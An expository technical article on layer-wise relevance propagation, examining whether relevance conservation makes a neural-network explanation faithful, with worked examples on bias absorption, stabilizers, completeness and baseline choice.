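# Relevance conservation in backward propagation and whether it makes an explanation faithful

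## What relevance conservation is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a technique for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts with the score the network computed, such as 5 for the class "cat", and moves backward one layer at a time, dividing the score among the units of each layer until every input has a share. The share of a unit or an input is its relevance. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and their relevances make up a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP and built it on one constraint, relevance conservation, which requires total relevance to stay the same from each layer to the next. The relevances of the inputs therefore add up to the score.

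### Neurons, scores and attributions

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer below produced, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products. Most neurons also add a constant of their own, the bias term. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In the networks to which researchers most often apply LRP this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Write a_i for the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ik for the weight on the connection from i to k, and b_k for the bias term of k. Then

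a_k = max(0, Σ_i a_i·w_ik + b_k)

where Σ_i stands for the sum over all neurons i of the lower layer. Training chooses the weights and bias terms, and they no longer change by the time anyone asks for an explanation.

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the values of these neurons are called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Explanations usually decompose a logit rather than a probability, since the probability of "cat" can fall merely because the score for "dog" went up. Below, f(x) is the logit of the class being explained for the input x. LRP sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to f(x) and the relevance of every other output neuron to zero (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*).

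An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input, that gives each input's contribution to f(x): positive if the input counted in favour of the class, negative if it counted against. In a linear model, each contribution is the input multiplied by its weight. Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. If the investments are 1,000 and 100, their contributions are 1,050 and 1,000, which add up to the predicted 2,050. In a ReLU network, contributions can't be read directly from the weights, because the effect of one input depends on which neurons are above zero, and that depends on all the other inputs.

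### The basic rule

LRP gets around this by treating each neuron as a small linear model of its own. A propagation rule fixes how a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, and the simplest rule has the name LRP-0. If neuron k has relevance R_k, the amount it passes down to neuron i is

R_i←k = (a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk) · R_k

The product a_i·w_ik is neuron i's contribution to neuron k in the forward pass, and the denominator is the sum of the contributions from all of k's inputs. Each input therefore receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If some contributions are positive and one is negative, the input with the negative contribution receives relevance of the opposite sign to the others. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, R_i = Σ_k R_i←k.

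Bach and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity influences the result only through R_k, the amount to be divided, so the rule works even for activation functions that have no derivative. They also note that the formula needs to be modified where the denominator is close to zero.

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, and no bias terms:

h1 = max(0, 3·x1 − x2)

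h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

f = 2·h1 + h2

At the input x = (1, 2), h1 is 3 − 2 = 1 and h2 is 1 + 2 = 3, so f = 2 + 3 = 5. The backward pass starts with relevance 5 at the output. The neuron h1 supplied 2 of the 5 and h2 supplied 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3.

Next, h1 divides its relevance of 2 between its inputs. These contributed 3 (from x1) and −2 (from x2), which sum to 1, so x1 receives 3/1 of the relevance, or 6, and x2 receives −2/1, or −4. For h2, the inputs contributed 1 and 2, which sum to 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2.

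| | From h1 | From h2 | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| x2 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The inputs end up with relevances of 7 and −2, which sum to the score of 5. The share given to x1 is larger than the whole score, which is possible because relevance can be negative, and here the −2 offsets the excess.

### Local, layer-wise and global conservation

Writers on LRP use "conservation" for three statements of different strength. Local conservation means that every neuron passes down exactly the relevance it received, Σ_i R_i←k = R_k. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Layer-wise conservation means that the relevances in one layer have the same sum as those in the next. Global conservation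 requires only that the relevances of the inputs sum to the network's output, f(x).

LRP-0 conserves relevance locally in any network without bias terms. Add up the fractions a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk over all inputs i, and the numerators sum to the denominator, so the fractions sum to 1 and the neuron passes down the whole of R_k. (A bias term enters the sum as well and takes a part of the relevance that no input gets.)

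Local conservation implies the two weaker statements, and the proof takes one line. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give it in this form:

Σ_k R_k = Σ_k Σ_i R_i←k = Σ_i Σ_k R_i←k = Σ_i R_i

The first step replaces each R_k by the amounts that k passed down, which local conservation permits. The middle step changes the order of summation. In the table above, this is the choice between adding the entries by column or by row, and both give 5. The last step uses the definition of R_i as everything that arrives at i. Adjacent layers therefore have equal totals. Since the total at the output is f(x), applying this equality to every layer shows that the relevances at the inputs also sum to f(x), which is global conservation.

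Relevance can be conserved from layer to layer without being conserved at each neuron. Suppose that in the small network h1 received 2 units and passed down 4, while h2 received 3 and passed down 1, each dividing its relevance between the inputs in the same proportions as before. The input relevances would be about 12.3 and −7.3, so both layers would still total 5, even though neither hidden neuron passed down the amount it received. Global conservation is weaker still, because the layers between the output and the inputs need not keep the same total. A backward pass could give the hidden neurons 2 and 2, losing one unit, and then scale everything up by a quarter on the next step. The inputs would sum to 5, but the hidden layer would sum to 4.

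Comparing the sum of a finished heatmap with the logit tests only whether an implementation conserves relevance globally. Errors of opposite sign inside the network can cancel and pass this test.

### Completeness and the choice of a baseline

Other attribution methods also have a sum rule, called completeness, which is easy to confuse with conservation. These methods measure contributions relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of anything to explain, such as an all-black image. An attribution is complete if its entries sum to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness constrains only the attributions to the inputs, not what happens in the layers between input and output.

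The best-known complete method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to x, takes the average of the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance x_i − x′_i that the input travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

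Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in f between the path's endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check on how comprehensively a method accounts for the output. They consider it most clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

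The baseline affects both the total attribution and how it is split between the inputs. In the earlier two-input network with x = (1, 2), f equals 1 at the baseline (0, 1). On the first half of the path from this baseline to x, h1 is zero and the derivatives of f are 1 and 1. On the second half, h1 is active and the derivatives are 7 and −1. The averages are 4 and 0, and each input changes by 1, so integrated gradients assigns 4 to x1 and 0 to x2. These sum to 4, which equals the difference in f between x and the baseline, 5 − 1, as completeness requires. With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 7 and −2, which sum to 5.

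Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, built a similar sum rule into a backward pass. Their method, DeepLIFT, first runs the baseline through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then distributes the output's difference from its baseline value among the differences in lower layers, so that the contributions always sum to the output difference, a property they call "summation to delta". Because this rule applies to intermediate layers as well as inputs, it resembles LRP's conservation more closely than integrated gradients does, but DeepLIFT conserves a difference from the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the user. They used an all-zero image for handwritten digits, and either the expected frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA.

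In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list layer-wise conservation and completeness as separate axioms and derive completeness from conservation. The derivation holds only if the baseline's score, f(x′), is zero, because relevance sums to f(x) under conservation but must sum to f(x) − f(x′) under completeness.

A ReLU network without bias terms meets the proviso at the all-zero input, and in such a network several methods become equivalent. The simplest is gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, x_i·∂f/∂x_i. In the two-input network, the derivatives at (1, 2) are 7 and −1, so the products are 7 and −2, the same as the LRP-0 relevances. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the basic proportional rule is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are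 ReLUs, apart from the small constant that keeps the rule's denominator away from zero.

Gradient times input can be complete even when f is not linear, as the example shows, although Sarpong and Commey write that it is complete only for linear f. Without bias terms, doubling every input doubles every activation and therefore the score, so f is linear along the line from the origin to x, and gradient times input equals f(x). With bias terms, gradient times input can differ greatly from the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, so gradient times input assigns 0 to x, while integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assigns it the full 1.

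### What the constraint was for

For each image, Bach and colleagues wanted to measure how much each pixel counted for or against the class. Making these amounts sum to the score gives them a common unit. They wanted to explain the value of f at x, and gradients alone were not enough because the slope of f at x has no direct relation to that value.

A Taylor expansion can also decompose the classifier's score f(x), by approximating it from the slopes at a nearby point x₀ where the classifier is undecided, f(x₀) = 0. This requires finding such a point, and in a neural network the nearest one may look identical to the original image, which makes the explanation uninformative. Relevance conservation makes it possible to decompose the score of an already trained network without a second point.

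In 2015, Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, not a specific algorithm, so rules that give different results can all count as LRP. They suggested narrowing the choice with a further constraint. When a neuron's summed input and its relevance are both positive, an input that contributes more to the neuron must receive at least as much relevance from it as an input that contributes less. They also noted that conservation alone doesn't make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful.

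Later work has often drawn stronger conclusions from conservation. Arras and colleagues write that global conservation lets us interpret each input's relevance as the share it contributed to the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes relevance as neither created nor destroyed across layers, and recommends LRP for auditing which variables a network relies on. These are claims about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the network computes, rather than how convincing it looks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from other qualities they might want in an explanation, and to treat it as a matter of degree.

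In practice, researchers already don't treat a correct sum as a guarantee that an explanation is faithful. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of networks trained on gene-activity data, says that LRP typically follows the conservation principle. The study nevertheless used a separate test to choose its propagation rules, masking the genes that each method ranked by relevance. For the two-input network, the scores (7, −2), (12.3, −7.3) and (2.5, 2.5) all add up to 5, and anyone could write down the last pair without looking at the weights. If the first pair describes the network's computation better than the other two, something besides the total has to explain why, and it is an open question how much conservation contributes to that.

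## Relevance absorbed by bias terms

The two-input network has no bias terms, so its relevances of 7 and −2 add up to exactly 5. Most trained networks have bias terms, and when LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions, some of it goes to the bias.

Arras and colleagues describe the bias terms as an extra neuron in each layer. Its activation is always 1, and the weight on its connection to neuron k is the bias b_k. The rule treats it like any other neuron, so it receives the fraction b_k/z_k of k's relevance R_k, where z_k = Σ_i a_i·w_ik + b_k is the sum k computes before applying its nonlinearity. The bias neuron has no connections to the layer below, so the relevance it receives is not passed on.

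Give h1 a bias of +1 and h2 a bias of −1:

h1 = max(0, 3·x1 − x2 + 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 2·h1 + h2

At x = (1, 2) both hidden neurons equal 2, so f = 4 + 2 = 6, and the hidden relevances are 4 and 2. The contributions to h1 are 3, −2 and 1 (from the bias), which sum to 2, so its relevance of 4 splits into 6, −4 and 2. The contributions to h2 are 1, 2 and −1, which also sum to 2, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1, 2 and −1.

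| | From h1 | From h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| x2 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Bias | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The relevances of the inputs sum to 5, one less than the score. Bach and colleagues give the relevance a neuron passes to its real inputs as R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k). For h1 this is 4·(1 − 1/2) = 2, half of what it received. For h2 it is 2·(1 + 1/2) = 3, more than it received, because its negative bias is assigned a share of −1. Bach and colleagues therefore write that the bias has absorbed "(or injected)" relevance.

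### Lost or preserved

Writers on LRP disagree about whether this violates conservation. Koenen and Wright (2023), who wrote the innsight software package for LRP and related methods, count the relevance as lost. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, they conclude that LRP only approximates the network's output because biases absorb part of the relevance. In one of their examples, the relevances for a network that predicts melanoma from a photograph and patient data didn't sum to the predictions, and they attribute this to the biases. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to networks that score how similar two inputs are. Their conservation theorem covers only ReLU networks in which every bias is zero.

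Arras and colleagues start their sums at index 0, the bias neuron, so each neuron passes down all the relevance it receives. They describe global conservation as exact except for the relevance absorbed by the biases and the stabilizer, a small constant added to the denominator. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, go further by giving each bias its own attribution, alongside those for the inputs. If the bias attributions are counted, no relevance is missing from the table above.

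Both sides would accept every number in the table but disagree about which entries belong in the sum. Counting the biases is more complicated in a deep network, because relevance that stops at a bias near the output doesn't appear in any lower layer. A lower layer's total therefore matches the score only if it includes the relevance absorbed by every bias between that layer and the output. Under either convention, a heatmap shows only the inputs, so a reader who sees 7 and −2 next to a score of 6 can't tell where the missing unit went unless the author also reports the bias shares.

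### The exact amount

In a ReLU network, a simple formula for the missing amount follows from the equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient times input. This equivalence requires the denominator z_k to include the bias. Ancona et al. proved it and credited earlier proofs to Shrikumar et al. (2016) and Kindermans et al. (2016).

The argument works down from the output and shows that every neuron's relevance is its activation times a derivative, R_k = a_k·∂f/∂a_k. At the output this is true by definition, since f·1 = f. Now suppose it's true for the neurons of one layer, and take a neuron k in that layer whose sum is positive. Its ReLU leaves the sum alone, so a_k = z_k, and the amount it passes to neuron i below is

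(a_i·w_ik / z_k) · a_k·∂f/∂a_k = a_i·w_ik·∂f/∂a_k

A neuron whose sum is negative has activation zero and passes no relevance down. The total relevance neuron i receives is a_i times the sum of w_ik·∂f/∂a_k over the active neurons k above it. By the chain rule, that sum equals ∂f/∂a_i, so the claim also holds one layer further down. Repeating this step down to the inputs gives each input x_i a relevance of x_i·∂f/∂x_i.

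The bias neuron gets its share by the same calculation, with b_k in place of a_i·w_ik. Its share is b_k·∂f/∂a_k. Raising the bias of an active neuron by a small amount raises its activation by the same amount, so this equals b_k·∂f/∂b_k. Subtracting all the bias shares from the output gives the sum over the inputs:

Σ_i R_i = f(x) − Σ_k b_k·∂f/∂b_k

In the example, the derivatives of f with respect to the two biases are 2 and 1. The biases therefore absorb 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 unit of relevance, and the inputs receive the remaining 6 − 1 = 5.

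Srinivas and Fleuret gave a shorter proof of the full decomposition for any ReLU network. They treat every bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1. The network then has no biases, so gradient times input sums to the output, and the extra inputs' part of that sum is the biases' share of the relevance. They note that Shrikumar and colleagues, among others, had already observed that including the biases restores completeness.

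The biases are constants, but the relevance they absorb stays the same only while the same neurons are active, because the derivatives depend on which ones are. At x = (0, 2), only h2 is active, so h1's bias absorbs nothing. The score f is 1, and the inputs receive 0 and 2, so the biases absorb −1. At another input, they absorb +1 out of a score of 6. Subtracting a fixed offset from every score therefore wouldn't make the scores equal the sums of the input relevances.

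LRP-0 isn't complete with respect to an all-zero baseline here either. At (0, 0), the bias of h1 alone produces an output of 2, so a complete attribution would sum to 6 − 2 = 4. The LRP-0 relevances sum to 5, which equals neither the score of 6 nor the difference of 4.

Biases sometimes receive all the relevance, as Srinivas and Fleuret show with the saturating function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The function has two biases, both equal to 1. The one outside the max receives the full output of 1, and the one inside receives nothing because its neuron is off.

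Constants can also enter a network through batch normalization, which many image classifiers use. A batch normalization layer subtracts the average activation measured during training and divides by the spread. The average is fixed after training, so subtracting it has the same effect as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret report that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks. Someone who checks only the parameters labelled "bias" could therefore miss most of the absorbed relevance.

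Curved activation functions add a further constant for gradient times input, though not for LRP-0. For example, tanh at z = 1 has a value of about 0.76 but a slope of only 0.42, so gradient times input accounts for 0.42 and leaves 0.34 unassigned. LRP-0 divides the neuron's relevance without using the slope, so it gives the input the whole 0.76. The softmax inside a transformer also has an implicit bias. The formula with derivatives doesn't describe LRP-0 for such functions, and the general formula for LRP-0 is the sum of the bias shares, Σ_k (b_k/z_k)·R_k.

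### Net and gross absorption

If the output neuron also has a bias of −1, then f = 2·h1 + h2 − 1 = 5 at x = (1, 2). The contributions to the output are 4, 2 and −1, which sum to 5, so the hidden neurons receive 4 and 2 as before. The inputs again receive 7 and −2, which now sum to the score.

This network's three biases absorbed 2, −1 and −1 units of relevance. The net absorption is zero, so the heatmap's total matches the logit and the network appears to conserve relevance. But the gross absorption, which is the sum of |b_k·∂f/∂b_k| over all biases, is 4 units on a score of 5. This sum shows how much relevance the biases absorbed, and it is no harder to compute than the heatmap.

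The input (1, 2) gets relevances of 7 and −2 in all three networks: the original one, the one with hidden biases, and the one with an output bias too. The relevances match because the same neurons are active with the same weights, which makes the gradients identical. The outputs are 5, 6 and 5, so the relevances sum to the output in the first and third networks. But the heatmap can't show that these two networks compute different functions. At (0, 2), the first outputs 2 and the third outputs 0.

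### Returning the relevance to the inputs

A heatmap shows only the inputs, so one might want to redistribute the bias shares to them. Bach and colleagues mention this possibility for neural networks, and for a linear model with V inputs they add b/V to each contribution. The same idea applied at every neuron splits each bias share equally among the neuron's inputs. In the example with f = 6, the bias of h1 has a relevance of 2 and the bias of h2 has −1, so each input receives 1 from the first and −0.5 from the second. The input relevances become 7 + 1 − 0.5 = 7.5 and −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

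A second repair leaves the biases out of the denominators, so that the fractions for the real inputs sum to 1. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) write LRP's rule this way in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, though they don't present it as a repair. The denominator for h1 is now 3 − 2 = 1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 12 and −8. The denominator for h2 is 1 + 2 = 3, so its relevance of 2 splits into 2/3 and 4/3.

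| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, biases keep their share | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Bias shares split equally | 7.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Biases left out of the denominators | 12.67 | −6.67 | 6 |

Both repairs conserve relevance exactly, at every neuron and for the network as a whole, so conservation can't show which is better. Yet the relevance they assign to each input differs by more than 5 units, nearly the size of the score.

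Equal splitting also gives relevance to inputs that have no effect on the network's output. If the network had a third input x3 whose weights were all zero, splitting the bias shares three ways would assign x3 a third of 2 and a third of −1, or about 0.33 in total, even though changing x3 never changes f. In an image, every pixel in a neuron's receptive field would get the same share of its bias, even pixels in a blank background.

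Leaving out the bias gives an ignored input no relevance, but it fails when a neuron is active only because of its bias. At x = (1, 3), the contributions to h1 are 3 and −3, which cancel, so the rule divides by zero. At x = (1, 3.5), the contributions are 3 and −3.5, which sum to −0.5, while the neuron's activation is 0.5 and its relevance is 1. The rule then gives x1 a relevance of −6 and x2 a relevance of +7. Both signs are wrong, because x1 raised the neuron's activation and x2 lowered it.

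DeepLIFT has no bias share to redistribute because, as Koenen and Wright point out, a constant present at both the baseline and the actual input cancels in the subtraction. On the f = 6 network with a baseline of (0, 0), it assigns about 6.67 to x1 and −2.67 to x2. These sum to 4, the difference between the output of 6 and the baseline output of 2. The baseline output is not attributed to either input, so 2 units of the full score remain unexplained.

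In image networks, the bias shares can also be shown without assigning them to particular pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so each position has its own copy of the filter's bias and its own bias share. Together, a filter's bias shares form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret enlarge these maps to the size of the image and add them to gradient times input. They call the resulting heatmap FullGrad and motivate it with an impossibility theorem about heatmaps that cover only the inputs. They tested it on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked as least important. This changed the output less for FullGrad than for any of the four other methods.

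That result suggests that the relevance held by biases contains information about where in the image the evidence lies. But the biases may not fully explain the result, because FullGrad also combines several layers, which most of its competitors don't. The version Srinivas and Fleuret tested also takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding them, so the total no longer equals the output. They could have kept the exact sum by skipping those steps, but they chose the processing that did well on their tests. On a different test, in which deleting pixels should turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a version that kept the signs worked much better.

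### Two packages, two answers

The choice of where to count a bias can also be built into software, where users may not notice it. Koenen and Wright compared innsight with other packages on 1,600 small, untrained networks. For LRP-0, its results matched those of innvestigate, an older package, apart from a few deviations that Koenen and Wright attribute mainly to numerical causes. Under another propagation rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, the two packages differed substantially, but only in networks with biases.

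To isolate the cause, Koenen and Wright reduced the network to a single neuron with weight 1, bias −0.25 and input 1, so its output is 0.75. They set the rule to distribute relevance only in proportion to the positive contributions. The input is the only positive contribution, so by the published formula it should get all the relevance, 0.75. The innsight package returns this value, but version 2.0.2 of innvestigate returns 1. Koenen and Wright think innvestigate probably adds the bias to the positive sum despite its negative sign, which would make the relevance 1/0.75 · 0.75 = 1.

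So one package conserves relevance, while the other produces a heatmap whose total exceeds the score by a third, for the same network and nominally the same rule. The discrepancy is easy to see with one neuron, but with thousands of biases of both signs, some of it would cancel in the total, and a user would have no reason to suspect that the packages treat biases differently.

### Moving a constant from the input to the bias

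All the choices so far take the biases as given. Kindermans and colleagues showed that the biases can be changed without affecting what the network does. They add a fixed vector m to every input and subtract w·m from the bias of every first-layer neuron with weights w. The two changes cancel in the neuron's sum, since w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b, so every activation, output and gradient stays the same.

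They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each to read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network had the same weights but took pixel values from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases changed to offset the shift. Both classified 98.3% of digits correctly. Heatmaps of the gradient alone were identical for the two networks, but those from gradient times input and LRP were different. Gradient times input has to differ, because the gradient stays the same while the input it multiplies changes. Pixels with the value 0 get no relevance, and these are the empty background in the first encoding and the fully inked strokes in the second.

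In the original two-input network without biases, we can shift both inputs by 1, so that x = (1, 2) becomes (2, 3), and compensate by giving both hidden neurons a bias of −2. The hidden activations are still 1 and 3, and f is still 5.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 and −2 (biases: 0) | 14 and −3 (biases: −6) |
| Bias shares split equally | 7 and −2 | 11 and −6 |
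| Biases left out of the denominators | 7 and −2 | 5.2 and −0.2 |

With both repairs, the relevances still sum to 5 after the shift, but the individual relevances change. Restoring conservation therefore doesn't make them independent of how the data is encoded.

A shift of (−1, −2) is more drastic, because it moves this input to (0, 0). The compensating biases are 1 and 3. LRP-0 then assigns zero relevance to both inputs and all 5 to the biases. Leaving out the biases means dividing by zero. Equal splitting gives each input 2.5, regardless of the weights. Kindermans and colleagues worked out the shift from the heatmap they wanted, using a drawing of a cat as the target attribution for a digit.

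One can object that the two networks expect different inputs and so aren't the same function, which may justify explaining them differently. Kindermans and colleagues observe that LRP corresponds to measuring contributions from an all-zero reference point, and shifting the data changes what zero means. Where zero has a natural meaning, such as no money invested, depending on it is harmless and perhaps even desirable. For pixels, the meaning of zero is mostly a convention. Bach and colleagues used two encodings for handwritten digits, one with the pixels normalized to an average of zero and one that ran from −1 for white to 1 for black. A reader who doesn't know the encoding can't tell what reference point a pixel's relevance is measured from.

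Choosing a better reference point helps in some cases. Integrated gradients passed the test when its reference point, or baseline, was a black image set to the lowest pixel value in the data, because that baseline moves with the shift. It failed with an all-zero baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, it failed with every baseline they tried. They suggest normalizing the data to correct for such shifts, but caution that this doesn't protect against every transformation.

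### Networks without biases

The remaining option is to build networks without bias terms. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) remove the bias from every layer and require all activation and pooling functions to scale with their input, as ReLU and max pooling do. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then gives the same result as gradient times input, as it did for the original two-input network, and there are no bias shares to account for.

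Hesse and colleagues removed the biases mainly to compute attributions faster. They use attributions during training to penalize a network for relying on features it shouldn't. Integrated gradients typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations for each attribution, but only one if the network has no biases. They tested how removing the biases affects predictive accuracy in two application domains and describe the effect as "surprisingly minor".

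A heatmap from a network without biases explains only that network. If the model in use has biases, deleting them changes its outputs, and training a second model without them gives an exact account of a different model. Removing biases also limits what a network can compute. Doubling an image's pixel values doubles every logit, so the predicted class can't depend on contrast around zero, and an all-zero image gives every class a score of 0. With a single input, a bias-free ReLU network computes a straight line on each side of zero, so it can't implement a threshold such as "respond only above 10" or the saturating function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). A constant input of 1 would restore thresholds, but it would act as a bias and absorb relevance like one.

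## Relevance absorbed by stabilizers, and totals that hide cancellation

A network without biases conserves relevance exactly under LRP-0, but the rule still divides by each neuron's summed input z_k. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_k is close to zero and the neuron's inputs can receive shares far larger than the relevance it had to divide. The usual remedy is the epsilon rule, or LRP-ε, which Arras and colleagues credit to Bach and colleagues:

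R_i←k = a_i·w_ik / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) · R_k

The stabilizer ε is a small positive number. The factor sign(z_k) is +1 or −1, so ε always pushes the denominator away from zero.

### How much a stabilizer absorbs

The numerators for all of a neuron's inputs, counting any bias as one of them, sum to z_k. The neuron therefore passes on the fraction |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε) of its relevance, and the stabilizer absorbs the rest:

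ε / (|z_k| + ε)

A neuron loses 1% of its relevance to the stabilizer ε when its sum is 99 times ε, and half when its sum equals ε. The share absorbed by a bias corresponds to a number the network added in the forward pass, whereas the stabilizer is added only in the backward pass.

In the original two-input network at x = (1, 2), the hidden neurons h1 and h2 have sums of 1 and 3 and relevances of 2 and 3. With ε = 1 at the hidden neurons only, the denominator is 2 instead of 1 for h1 and 4 instead of 3 for h2.

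| | From h1 | From h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| x2 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Stabilizer | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The inputs receive 3.25 of the 5 units. The weakly activated neuron h1 loses half of its relevance, while h2 loses only a quarter.

Some papers, including *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), print the rule with a plain +ε. This makes no difference for hidden ReLU neurons, because a neuron with a negative sum has no relevance to pass on. But the sum can be negative at an output, or at an active neuron with a curved activation function such as tanh. If z = −0.3 and ε = 0.1, the denominator becomes −0.2 and the neuron passes on 1.5 times the relevance it received. At z = −0.1 the rule divides by zero, which the stabilizer is meant to prevent.

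### Small losses in a deep network

Relevance losses compound across layers. If each layer keeps 99% of the relevance it receives, about 61% is left after 50 layers (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). An ε that seems negligible at any one layer can therefore leave the heatmap's total well below the logit.

That calculation assumes that every layer loses the same fraction of the total, which may not be true when some relevances are positive and others negative. Suppose two neurons have relevances of 10 and −9. If the first loses 10% and the second loses nothing, the total falls from 1 to 0. If instead the second loses a third and the first loses nothing, the total rises from 1 to 4. A stabilizer always shrinks the relevance an individual neuron passes on, but it can raise or lower the layer's total. As with biases, a small gap between the heatmap's total and the logit doesn't prove that little relevance was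 lost.

### Exact totals from contributions that cancel

If a neuron has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, the contributions sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 assigns 1,000 to the first input and −999 to the second. These shares sum to 1, as conservation requires, but they are useless for explaining where the neuron's relevance came from.

Suppose the network's score f is ten times this neuron's activation, so f = 1. Setting the first input to zero switches the neuron off and lowers the score by only 1, although the input's relevance is 1,000. The shares are also sensitive to small changes. If the first contribution falls by 0.2%, from 100 to 99.8, the neuron switches off and both relevances become zero, while the score falls only from 1 to 0.

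The shares are large because two large contributions oppose each other, not only because the denominator is small. LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network, so each share is the contribution times the derivative, here 100·10 and −99.9·10.

With ε = 0.1, the denominator doubles to 0.2, and the shares become 500 and −499.5. They sum to 0.5, so the stabilizer has absorbed half of the relevance, yet each share is still about 500 times the size of the neuron's relevance. Reducing both shares to the size of the neuron's relevance requires an ε of about 100, which absorbs 99.9% of that relevance.

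No other choice of ε avoids this trade-off, because the epsilon rule multiplies all of a neuron's contributions by the same factor. Contributions of 100 and −99.9 sum to 0.1, so only a factor of 10 conserves a relevance of 1, and the resulting shares are 1,000 and −999. When contributions nearly cancel like this, any rule that keeps the shares proportional to them has to give up either exact conservation or numerical stability.

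The stabilizer does remove the abrupt jump, though. As the neuron's sum falls toward zero, the first input's relevance declines smoothly, from 500 at a sum of 0.1 to about 91 at 0.01.

Trained networks show similar symptoms. Nyiri and Gibaru trained a network with three fully connected layers to read handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but many of the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest had little to do with the digit. They blame small denominators. The formula they print for LRP-0 also leaves the bias out of the sum, which allows a denominator near zero even for a strongly active neuron, so cancellation between inputs may not account for all of the noise. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to image transformers, describes the plain epsilon rule as conserving relevance but noisy at the pixel level. (It conserves relevance only to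 the extent that ε is negligible.)

### Large stabilizers on purpose

Many users want ε to absorb relevance as well as prevent division by zero, so the smallest value that prevents it is not always best for them. Arras and colleagues explain that the stabilizer absorbs relevance where contributions are "weak or contradictory", and that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors. Each path from an input to the output keeps its LRP-0 relevance multiplied by |z| / (|z| + ε) for every neuron along it, where z is the neuron's sum of contributions, so paths through neurons with small |z| lose the largest share of their relevance.

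The rule depends only on the sum of a neuron's contributions, so it can't distinguish weak contributions from contradictory ones. A neuron with a single contribution of 0.1 loses the same fraction of its relevance as the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9.

A large ε can also change what a heatmap says about an input. In the two-input network, x2 receives −4/(1 + ε) through h1 and 6/(3 + ε) through h2:

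| ε at the hidden neurons | x1 | x2 | Total | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.05 |

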